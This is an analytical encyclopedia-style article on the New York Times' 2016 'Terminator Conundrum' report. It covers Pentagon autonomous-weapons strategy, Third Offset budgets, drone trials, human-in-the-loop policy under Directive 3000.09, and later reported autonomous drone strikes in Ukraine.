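# "The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'": the New York Times on autonomous weapons, October 2016

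## What the article reported and why it appeared in 2016

*The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Rosenberg and Markoff, 2016) described how the United States military was building its plans around artificial intelligence (AI), and how much freedom it might give its weapons. The New York Times published the article online on 25 October 2016 and ran it on the front page of the New York edition the next day, under the headline "At Heart of U.S. Strategy, Weapons That Can Think". Matthew Rosenberg covered the Pentagon for the paper and John Markoff covered technology. The online title comes from General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, who used "Terminator conundrum" to describe the questions raised by machines that run on AI and can kill.

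The article opens on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, where a small drone searches a mock village for men with replica rifles. It reports that the Pentagon, "almost unnoticed outside defense circles", had put AI at the center of its plan to remain the world's dominant military power and was spending billions of dollars on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It lists robotic fighter jets to fly beside crewed ones, missiles that can decide what to attack, and ships that can track a submarine for thousands of miles without help. Officials justify the effort by pointing to China and Russia. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, promises that people will continue to make life-and-death decisions, while scientists warn of an arms race in an open letter.

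The article's central claim was that the military no longer debated whether to build autonomous weapons, only how much independence to give them. Selva estimated that the United States was about a decade from being able to build a robot that decides by itself whom to kill, and said it had no intention of building one. The reporters found no consensus inside the Pentagon on whether to seek a treaty against such machines or to build some to match an enemy's.

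The rest of the article is about whether the plan can work and whether its limits can last. Robert Work explains "centaur warfighting", his idea, taken from a chess result, that people and machines fight better together than either does alone. Outside experts doubt that America can keep a lead in a technology that comes mostly from commercial companies. An F-35 pilot wishes Apple or Google would help with the software, and the reporters add that the jet's voice commands are useful for little besides changing radio channels. The last part contrasts the Pentagon's written standard for human judgment with the stricter one its critics want, and ends with a comparison to submarine warfare in the Second World War.

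Markoff had been following the subject for two years. In November 2014 he wrote about missiles that choose what to attack. The New York Times' *Pentagon Turns to Silicon Valley for Edge in Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) then introduced readers to centaur warfighting and the strategy behind it. "Almost unnoticed" was therefore a slight exaggeration, at least for readers of the paper's technology pages.

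### The Third Offset Strategy

That strategy was the Third Offset, the Pentagon's mid-2010s plan to regain a military lead over China and Russia through new technology. An "offset" makes up for an enemy's strength without copying it. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech given in Brussels in the spring of 2016, Work said the United States would never try to match its opponents tank for tank or plane for plane.

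The "third" refers to two earlier Cold War episodes, which Work described in a public discussion transcribed in Brookings Institution's *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016). In the 1950s President Eisenhower asked how many NATO divisions it would take to deter the Soviet Union by conventional means, and his planners answered 92. Eisenhower would not pay for an army of that size and relied on battlefield nuclear weapons instead. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms and the threat was no longer credible, so the Pentagon turned to highly accurate conventional weapons and the networks that find targets for them. According to Work, China and Russia had roughly caught up in those as well by 2016.

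The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, told Work that the one competition the United States had to win was putting AI and autonomy into battle networks. A battle network links a grid of sensors, a grid for command and communications, and a grid of aircraft, guns and other means of acting on the enemy. Work's example was British air defense in 1940, in which radar and lookouts reported to underground command posts, which sent up the fighters.

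Work named five areas to start with:

- machines that learn from large amounts of data;
- "human-machine collaboration", in which a computer helps a person decide;
- "assisted human operations", such as exoskeletons and wearable electronics;
- "combat teaming" of crewed and uncrewed vehicles;
- better autonomous weapons.

Only the last item is about weapons that act for themselves, and some of the projects under it were modest. According to Defense Daily, one example Work gave was modifying an existing bomb to fly without GPS. Such a bomb would find its own way to a target but, unlike a Terminator, would not choose the target itself.

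Work and Selva, the article's two main official sources, were in charge of the program it describes. Since 2014, Work had been deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-in-command, a job he compared to that of a company's chief operating officer. He had spent 27 years in the Marine Corps and then led a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Selva, an Air Force general, was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers who advise the president and the secretary of defense. Work told Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, that he and Selva chaired the panel overseeing the Third Offset with the deputy director of national intelligence, and that it met at least once a quarter. Running the program made the two men well informed, but it also gave them a reason to present it as both urgent and safe.

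Rosenberg and Markoff do not say what prompted the piece, but several events that year help explain the timing. In February 2016 the Pentagon sent Congress its first budget with a published sum for the Third Offset. In March AlphaGo, a program from Google, beat a Go champion in four games out of five, which Work said his department had not expected for several years. The Obama administration was also about to end. Work said in Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef Work Details 2017 Budget* (2016) that he wanted to give the next administration as many demonstrations as possible to choose from, and that he needed another year of thinking before making any "firm bets". He and his colleagues promoted the strategy hard all year. Three days after the article came out, a Washington think tank held a day-long conference on it, where Ashton Carter, then secretary of defense, praised Work and Selva for leading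 it (Carter 2016, *Secretary of Defense Speech*).

Work did not always describe the strategy as the Times did. When people said it was about AI and autonomy, he answered "We say no", according to Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech*. He saw it as a strategy about networks in which people and machines work together. Yet in Brussels two months later he called AI and autonomy its "technological sauce". The reporters' word "center" fairly describes the technology's place in the Third Offset, but it overstates its place in American defense strategy as a whole, since Work described the Third Offset only as an effort to strengthen conventional deterrence.

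### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The article's central claim depends on the terms "autonomous" and "semiautonomous", but it defines neither. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A semiautonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semiautonomous, however sophisticated its guidance is.

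The "loop" is the series of steps from finding a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it.

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against missiles, was already on the autonomous side of this line. Work told the Brookings Institution audience that it has had an automatic setting since 1986, because no crew can sort out 60 missiles arriving at two or three times the speed of sound. Once the crew switches the setting on, the system decides which threats to shoot at and how many interceptors to use. If this kind of defense counts as an autonomous weapon, the United States had decided to build such weapons long before 2016. If the term means a robot that goes out and picks people to kill, the article reports Selva saying that the United States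 did not intend to build one. The article's central claim is true of a range of weapons between those two cases, but the article does not define that range.

The phrase "groups of targets" can be read broadly or narrowly. Work described an American air commander in 1944 who told his pilots to attack an aircraft carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on. He said autonomous weapons would get the same kind of list, so a human would be in control. But a person who writes "any carrier, then any battleship" has chosen categories, and the machine finds and picks the ship. Whether that weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how broad a group can be while still counting as a target chosen by a human.

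### The $18 billion and the $3 billion

Rosenberg and Markoff write that the Pentagon's latest budget outlined $18 billion "over three years" for technologies that included those needed for autonomous weapons. They later write that $3 billion of this was for "human-machine combat teaming" over the next five years. The two periods are inconsistent, since part of a three-year sum cannot cover five years.

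The $18 billion was planned over five years, not three. On the day of the budget's release, Defense News' *Defense Department Budget $18B Over FYDP for Third Offset* (2016) reported $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in fiscal 2017 and $18 billion over the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's rolling five-year plan. In the Department of Defense's *FY2017 Budget Request Overview Book* (2016), that plan covers fiscal 2017 to 2021. Inside Defense also gave the period as "the next five years". Five years at $3.6 billion come to exactly $18 billion. Over three years, the same total would mean $6 billion a year, so the error inflates the annual rate by two-thirds. The correct period was also in print when the article ran, in Quencez (2016), a policy paper from the same month that gives the $18 billion as running until 2021.

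Defense News got its breakdown from an unnamed senior official. Work publicly listed five areas but gave no dollar amounts. The official's items add up to $11.7 billion. Inside Defense reported that more than $6 billion of the overall total was secret, which accounts for the difference between that total and the official's figures.

| Purpose | Planned spending, fiscal 2017–2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Overcoming defenses that keep US forces out of a region | $3.0 billion |
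| Submarines and undersea warfare | $3.0 billion |
| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | $3.0 billion |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | $1.7 billion |
| Guided munitions | $0.5 billion |
| Wargames and trials of new concepts | $0.5 billion |
| Remainder, apparently the secret programs | about $6.3 billion |

The article gives the correct amount and period for the $3 billion, but its label is too narrow. The budget item covered collaboration as well as combat teaming, and Work distinguished between them. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he defined collaboration as using a computer to help a human make better decisions, which could mean a better cockpit display. Nobody has published how the $3 billion was divided between the two. Over five years, it averaged $600 million a year, about a tenth of one percent of the $582.7 billion that the Pentagon requested for 2017.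 The article calls the sum relatively small, but comparing a five-year figure with a one-year budget makes it look bigger than it was.

The $18 billion figure is imprecise. Mike McCord, the Pentagon's comptroller, told Defense News that no tag in the budget system marks a program as part of the Third Offset, so someone had to decide which programs to count. The first version of the Defense News story put the Third Offset at $35 million, about a hundredth of the later figure for 2017. An official then called to explain that this was only the science and technology portion. Federal News Network noted a tendency to put the Third Offset label on anything high-tech.

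None of the published items is called "autonomous weapons". Some of the undersea money may have gone to uncrewed submarines, and some of the secret money to weapons that choose their own targets, but the public figures are not detailed enough to calculate a share. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) puts the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI in fiscal 2016 at just over $600 million, a sixth of what the Third Offset was to get the following year. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out secret work and a weapon can be autonomous without much AI, but it suggests that the $18 billion was not all for thinking machines.

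That idea caught on anyway. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, published some time after July 2018, argues for a ban. As proof that the United States leads in autonomous systems, it says $18 billion was "slated for investment from 2016 to 2020", without mentioning that the money also covered submarines, cyber defense and wargames. The Times was more careful and wrote "technologies that included", though a reader could easily miss that phrase in an article about killer robots. Scientific American probably did not take the number straight from the Times, because it gives a five-year period, though one that starts a year early.

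The same thing had happened before the budget existed. In December 2015 Reuters reported that the Pentagon would ask for $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations of new technology. Conn (2015), in *Pentagon Seeks $12-$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, quoted that report and described the request as money to develop AI weapons. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the scientists' open letter.

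Sums on this scale have since been proposed for autonomy alone. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that develops and fields large numbers of uncrewed systems, had $225 million in fiscal 2026, and the proposal for fiscal 2027 is $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. That one-year sum is three times the Third Offset's five-year total. It needs the same care as the older figure, though, because uncrewed systems also include drones that pilots fly by remote control.

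## What tests and combat show: the Cape Cod drone, chess teams and weapons used since

Rosenberg and Markoff's evidence that any of this technology worked came mostly from a day of drone trials in August 2016 at Camp Edwards, a military training site on Cape Cod. The aircraft was a six-rotor type that anyone could buy on Amazon, but it ran software that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, had been developing for about a year. The target was a replica of a Middle Eastern village, where about half a dozen men with imitation AK-47s played insurgents.

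### The drone at Camp Edwards

People switched the drone on and set where it should go and what it should look for. The software then flew it without human steering, choosing the path, picking people out of the camera image and moving closer to anything it could not quickly identify. The drone was unarmed, so when it locked onto a man in the shadows, it only marked him with a purple rectangle on the engineers' video feed.

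The drone tracked moving cars and found men hiding along walls. When a photographer crouched and pointed a camera at it, a pose that soldiers have misread with fatal results, it treated the photographer as harmless. It performed worst over the mosque, where the software had trouble telling whether a minaret was part of the building or an armed man.

The video of the photographer is weaker evidence than it seems, because software that overlooked him entirely would produce the same video as software that recognized his camera and dismissed it. Rosenberg and Markoff do not explain how anyone knew which had happened. They also credit the drone with telling "soldier from civilian", but the visible difference in the village was a rifle, which a civilian may also own and a fighter may have put down.

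The reporters give no counts of passes, misses or false alarms. Even if the drone found all six gunmen, that would be weak evidence of a low miss rate, because software that missed 39 percent of gunmen would still find all six one time in twenty. False alarms matter more in a real town. If six gunmen are among 10,000 residents and the software wrongly marks one harmless person in a hundred, it marks about 100 innocent people. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand, engineers would need to test the software on about 3,000 harmless people, in varied light, clothing and streets, without a single false alarm.

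The article does not name the program, but it was very probably Squad X Core Technologies, an effort to give foot soldiers the sensors and precise weapons that vehicles already carry. Major Christopher Orlowski, the DARPA manager quoted in the article, ran that program, according to DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015). Its aims included automatic detection of threats up to 1,000 meters away and drones that work alongside a squad, and DARPA announced the first contracts eight months before the trial. The location is weaker evidence because a different DARPA program, Fast Lightweight Autonomy, also flew small drones in a hangar on Cape Cod that January, according to Sandland's *Otis ANG Base hosts autonomous UAV testing*.

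Squad X also produced a more revealing test, which Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, recounts in a 2023 book. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a detector to train it to recognize people. On the seventh day they tried to touch the robot unnoticed, and all eight escaped detection. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The software had been trained on people walking and recognized little else.

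Scharre warned that the result did not show what AI could do even by 2023, and the detector may not have been the one on the Cape Cod drone. The Marines' test added opponents who tried to fool the detector. At Camp Edwards the men hid, but the reporters don't describe anyone trying to look like something other than a man, and one of those holding a fake rifle was an engineer.

### Whether arming it would be easy

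Rosenberg and Markoff write that the drone "could also easily be armed". They say the tricky part is making a machine predictable enough to be safe and flexible enough to handle a changing situation. Once engineers have done that, they write, "telling it whom or what to shoot is easy", because weapons that hit only certain kinds of targets already exist.

They are right about the hardware, as small armed drones in Ukraine have since shown. They are also right about *what* to shoot, if the target has a distinctive signature. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study for the research organization CNA, traces such weapons back to a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on sound. Philip Root, a DARPA official who worked on the problem, told Scharre that a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, whereas a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a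 weapon.

Deciding whom to shoot is a different problem, because a person's shape does not show whether they are a combatant. Scharre said in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) that machines "aren't very good at that today". He was advising a DARPA program called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, which was meant to help troops tell hostile people from innocent ones. Its drone would approach a stranger, give an instruction such as "turn north" and record the response, and a human would then judge the risk. Williams (2019), in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, lists four companies for the program's first phase, and three of them had also held Squad X contracts. So about three years after the Cape Cod trial, much the same group of contractors was still working on this step, which the Times article had called easy.

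Testing was a further obstacle. Pentagon policy already required proof that such weapons would work as intended against enemies who adapt, and Ilachinski argued that existing test methods could not provide it. An autonomous system has too many possible states to check one by one, its behavior depends on surroundings that nobody can fully specify, and a system that learns in the field may need to be recertified repeatedly. The article's phrase "once that is mastered" covers some of this, but nearly all of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

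Software from Squad X was still flying on a commercial drone in 2025, and the drone was still used for scouting. A press release from Scientific Systems (2025), one of the original contractors, describes an Army exercise in which soldiers pointed lasers at possible threats and the drone took off by itself to look more closely. It sent back pictures, and the soldiers decided which threats were real.

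### The chess result behind centaur warfighting

Work's larger idea, centaur warfighting, had an even narrower basis. He told Rosenberg and Markoff that it came from *Average Is Over*, a 2013 book in which the economist Tyler Cowen briefly mentions the result of a "freestyle" chess tournament, played online in June 2005. Entrants could combine humans and computers however they liked, and the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their national ratings were 1685 and 1398, while a grandmaster's is usually above 2500.

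According to the article, two average players beat "both human chess champions and chess-playing supercomputers". "Average" is fair, but "champions" misleads because the grandmasters they defeated also had computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, were eliminated in the main section, while the amateurs qualified easily. The amateurs certainly finished ahead of Hydra, though that doesn't mean they beat it.

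The tournament did support pairing people with machines, though. By the knockout rounds, only one entrant was running without human help, and a grandmaster with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

The former world champion Garry Kasparov (2010) made the result famous in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, and he drew a different lesson from it than Work did. Work spoke of using "the tactical ingenuity of the computer to improve the strategic ingenuity of the human". But strategy was the grandmasters' strength, and Kasparov credited the amateurs with skill at handling their computers and getting them to analyze the right positions deeply. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, reports his formula that a weak human with a machine and a better process is superior to a strong human with a machine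 and a worse process. A military that took this seriously would put its effort into procedures and operator training. It would not be enough to buy an ordinary commander a brilliant computer, which is roughly what the article has Work envisioning.

The human advantage also faded quickly. A Czech pair still won the fourth freestyle event in October 2006. By June 2007, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the preliminary round of the sixth. That was only a preliminary, but engines have improved enormously since. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over one move, nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw, so a human partner can add very little. Kasparov later wrote that machines will be better at chess for the rest of human history. The 2005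 result was eleven years old when Work offered it as a guide to future war, and it came from a brief period when computers were strong but still had weaknesses a person could cover.

Research on other tasks offers little more support for the idea. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the human was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. The combination did worse at making decisions, which would include judging whether a figure on a screen is a threat, than at creating content.

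Human judgment should stay valuable for longer in war than in chess, because a commander cannot see the whole battlefield and the enemy does not keep to fixed rules. But a ship's crew facing a volley of missiles has only seconds to act, while the chess amateurs of 2005 had time to compare their computers' suggestions. All this leaves the moral and legal case for keeping a person in the loop intact, but it weakens Work's claim that the person will also make the weapon fight better.

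### The jets, the missiles and the ships

The weapons that the article lists without naming are fairly easy to identify, and they have had very different careers.

In 2016 the robotic fighter jets were mostly a plan. Their successor is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a family of uncrewed jets meant to fly with piloted fighters. Two competing prototypes, by General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cites the program as an American effort to build in legal limits from the start, by allowing autonomy in sensing and coordination but not in the final decision to use force.

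The missile that can "decide what to attack" is almost certainly the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, the subject of Markoff's 2014 story. It uses its own sensors to find a particular ship among others. It is the only item on the list that became an ordinary weapon, entering service with the Air Force in 2018 and the Navy in 2019. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because people choose the target before launch.

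The article overstates the program's progress when it reports that the Pentagon "has built ships" that stalk submarines over thousands of miles. Army Recognition's *DARPA's ACTUV Unmanned Vessel Helps TALONS Take Flight in Successful Joint Test* (2016) describes a single demonstration vessel in open-water trials off California, which had just sailed with its first payload, a raised sensor mast. The vessel was designed to follow a submarine across an ocean but had not yet done so. The Navy took it over in 2018 under the name *Sea Hunter*, later added a sister ship, and used the pair largely to learn how uncrewed vessels might sail with a fleet.

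### Autonomous weapons in combat

The earliest widely cited case of a machine reported to have killed on its own is from Libya. In 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces had been attacked the year before with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. The panel said the drone could attack without a link to an operator, but did not state that one had killed anyone in that mode. The manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each attack. The case shows little more than that such a drone was probably on the battlefield.

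New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a far more explicit claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He described a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the drones had no connection and sent no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". Human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

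If that is accurate, these were autonomous weapons on any definition, because people chose only the area and the machines chose every target inside it. Arming a drone is indeed easy when it doesn't have to distinguish between targets, and the software in this test was set to attack whatever it found. The test therefore avoided the problem that had troubled the Cape Cod drone, which was telling a fighter from a photographer.

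The story is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Every account traces back to Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed his account, and nobody outside the test has verified it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, so he also has a commercial interest. The later flight could show how many people had died, but it could hardly establish what had killed them at a contested front line. The claim has also become more specific in retelling. "A couple of soldiers" became two Russian soldiers in *Line Crossed?* and "at least two combatants" in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Kokhanovskyy did speak at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, about something his government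 officially forbids, which makes his account somewhat more credible.

A later case, which the New York Times reported in August 2026, left physical evidence. On July 6 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, the youngest a 19-year-old student. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that operators directed the drone to the gas station, and that in the last stretch of the flight it picked its own target with software trained to recognize propane tanks. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with object-recognition code that was unencrypted and still readable. The computer is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Most of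 those who examined the remains were Ukrainian, and so on one side of the war, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) went further than these facts support. The operators had chosen a place and a kind of object, so a lawyer could argue that they had selected a group of targets and that the weapon was only semi-autonomous. The three victims died when the drone failed to get around a building on its way to the tanks and blew up beside it; the software had not picked them out. Having a person approve the tanks as a target beforehand would not have prevented those deaths, but a person watching the flight with the power to call it off might have.

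## What officials said and what the written rule requires

Policy determines whether a person must be able to call off an attack, and Rosenberg and Markoff relied mainly on Work and Selva for their account of policy. Selva had been discussing the problem in public for most of 2016, and his fuller remarks are less definite than the article's summary of them.

### Selva's conundrum

Selva spoke of the "terminator conundrum" at the Brookings Institution on January 21, 2016, after the moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, asked about uncrewed trucks and submarines. According to the Brookings transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he answered that the military could already build vehicles that steer themselves on land, at sea and in the air. He said the difficulty would come when such a machine could kill and had an intelligence of its own. Supposing that anyone could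 build a vehicle with a mind, he asked, "How are we going to know what's in the vehicle's mind?" He also asked how engineers would document it, understand it and be certain what it was going to do. He thought building the vehicle was relatively simple by comparison.

O'Hanlon said that a smart sea mine already explodes when it detects a certain sound. Researchers had also long proposed small munitions that would circle over a tank army's likely route and attack whatever looked or sounded like a target. Selva replied that these were "robotic, but not intelligent", because an engineer writes the target's signature into the code and testers work on the weapon until they know precisely what it will do. With AI, Selva said, he might tell a weapon to learn the signature itself and then identify a target, but he would go no further, and a human would decide whether to attack.

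Selva cared about whether engineers had written the machine's definition of a target or the machine had learned it. The Pentagon's written rule, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator picked the target. A munition that hunts for tanks on its own is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if it contains no AI. Officials and reporters used "autonomous weapon" in both senses in 2016, which probably explains some of the contradictions in what they said.

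One of Selva's best-known lines, "who wants to cross it first?", was originally about embedding electronics in human beings, as Breaking Defense's *‘The Terminator Conundrum’* reported. Seven months later, Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) quoted it as his definition of the Terminator conundrum. He had said something similar about weapons at the January event, so the mistake did little harm.

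Selva was firmer about American intentions in August 2016, when he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said the Pentagon checks whether its new tools "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy" and called that "a fairly bright line". Garamone (2016) reported the remarks for the Pentagon's news service. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’*, Selva also thought the country could get "dangerously close" to the line.

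Selva thought the United States should not build a machine that decides to kill, but he was much less sure what it should do if someone else built one. He wanted international rules, although he expected states and armed groups to break them, as they break the bans on chemical weapons. Without an agreed limit, he argued, nobody has a baseline for judging whether another country has crossed it. But he had no rule to propose. "I don't know what the something is," he said, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *No. 2 U.S. Military Officer* (2016).

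Rosenberg and Markoff present the Pentagon's choice as one between seeking a treaty and building machines to match an enemy's. They leave out learning to defeat those machines. In the same week as the CSIS talk, the Defense Science Board recommended preparing to do that. The Washington Examiner reported that the board called adversaries' use of autonomy inevitable and found the Pentagon's knowledge of the subject fragmented. Selva later told senators that the United States should study such technologies to find and exploit their weaknesses.

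Selva said this on July 18, 2017, at a hearing on his second term. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Senator Gary Peters described the Pentagon's policy as a promise that no machine would take lethal action "without a human operator in the decision-making loop". Directive 3000.09 contains no such promise, but Selva did not correct him. He predicted "a raucous debate" over taking humans out of the decision and called himself "an advocate for keeping that restriction". WTVR's *US general warns of out of control killer robots* (2017) then said that the directive requires a human operator in the decision.

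### The ten-year estimate

The article also credits Selva, the country's second most senior military officer, with an estimate that he had attributed to technologists. "We're told by the technologists that we're a decade or so away," he said at CSIS, as the Washington Free Beacon quoted him. The published accounts do not name the technologists or explain how they reached the figure. Military.com's *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* credited the estimate to scientists. Mulrine Grobe (2016), in *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously*, quoted "a decade or so" as Selva's own view, and the Times did much the same in October.

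Selva's number covered "a wholly robotic system" that decides at the last moment whether to use lethal force. He excluded cruise missiles and mines, which a person targets and releases. Yet according to Garamone's report of the same talk, a completely robotic system that can decide to cause harm is already possible. "It's not terribly refined, it's not terribly good, but it is here," Selva said.

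The two remarks are compatible if a crude version existed in 2016 and a good one was ten years away. That reading depends on how good the machine has to be, which Selva did not specify. Scharre (2017) argued in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons* that simple autonomous weapons were possible with existing technology. More than thirty countries had defensive systems with automatic modes. Israel's Harpy drone went further. It could circle over an area, search for enemy radars and attack them without human approval. Five countries had bought it, including China, which had reportedly copied it.

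The combat record supports Scharre. If the Ukrainian drone maker's account is true, machines chose and killed people in about 2024, eight years after Selva spoke, using software that did not distinguish soldiers from anyone else. It is far harder to build a machine that can judge whether to kill a particular person reliably enough to satisfy a military lawyer, and no armed force has publicly shown one in combat. AI has improved so much since 2016 that the main obstacle may now be proving such a machine reliable. The ten-year estimate was probably too long for robots that kill on their own, though somewhat too short for ones that do it with good judgment.

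Selva's view of the timing varied. In the Senate he said robots that nobody knows how to control were "way off in the future". In June 2019, according to the Brookings Institution's *The future of US defense strategy*, he said the United States was not yet developing robots that carry out tasks without human intervention.

### Work's promise and Kendall's objection

Work told Rosenberg and Markoff that "there will always be a man in the loop" in decisions over life and death. Ashton Carter also used the word "always", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*. The phrase could also describe existing equipment. Garamone wrote in *Vice Chairman* that there is "always a human in the loop" when reporting Selva's point that somebody is flying every remotely piloted aircraft.

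Taken literally, Work's promise conflicted with the automatic setting of the Aegis system, which he had explained himself. Work could have answered that shooting down a missile is not a life-and-death decision, but it would be one if the system mistook an airliner for a missile.

Work also had doubts that the article does not mention. Slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, quote him in May 2016 asking how the United States would respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". When he said "always", he was stating an intention, and he had already considered the circumstances that would test it.

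Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, raised the same worry at an Army conference in August 2016. According to Breaking Defense, he described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," Kendall said. He warned that others would do it and that the United States would be at "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. Kendall said Work might be right that people and machines together decide better than machines alone, but he did not know "how long it will be true".

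Kendall's argument mixes two reasons why an enemy might be faster. The first is that a tank that fires back by itself saves the time a person needs to press the trigger. The second is that an army that does not worry about civilians can skip the checks that slow others down. Such an army would have that advantage with human gunners too, so only the first reason is an argument for autonomy.

Army leaders' replies were mostly about civilians. Patrick Murphy, the Army's second-ranking civilian, said the Army would not compromise its values on collateral damage. General David Perkins, who ran its training and doctrine, compared autonomous weapons to artillery. Nobody can stop a shell after it is fired, he said, even if a school bus drives into its path, so soldiers have to judge the risks beforehand. This explains well how human judgment can come before a shot, but a gunner decides where to aim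 a shell, whereas a weapon that searches for its own target might select the bus as its target.

A Pentagon spokesman then said that Kendall had never suggested a change of policy. That is hard to reconcile with Kendall's warning about what would happen "if we don't".

The following year, Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* reported that Selva had called Kendall's argument "very compelling". The Senate Armed Services Committee transcript does not support this. Selva was answering a general question about research, and used those words about what AI and robotics could do for the speed and accuracy of command. Nobody in the exchange mentioned Kendall. When Peters turned to lethal decisions, Selva argued against handing them to machines.

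Kendall also misquoted the policy he was worried about, saying it required "meaningful human control", which is the critics' phrase. It actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kendall was one of the three officials who had to approve any new autonomous weapon outside the directive's exemptions. If even he got the rule wrong, it is not surprising that a senator and several reporters did too.

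### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Carter signed the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as deputy secretary. Kathleen Hicks, who had hosted Selva on stage at CSIS, signed its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), when she held the same post.

Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a person to approve each attack. The directive has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if every attack needed a person's consent.

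A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding whether and where to launch the weapon and how long it may operate, knowing what it looks for and how it can fail. The weapon then has to stay within those limits. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator.

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Under the 2023 version of the rule, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check that the weapon allows for human judgment, that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that it is tested against an opponent who fights back, and that lawyers have examined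 it.

Some weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised systems, such as Aegis, that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target only equipment;
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and target only equipment;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

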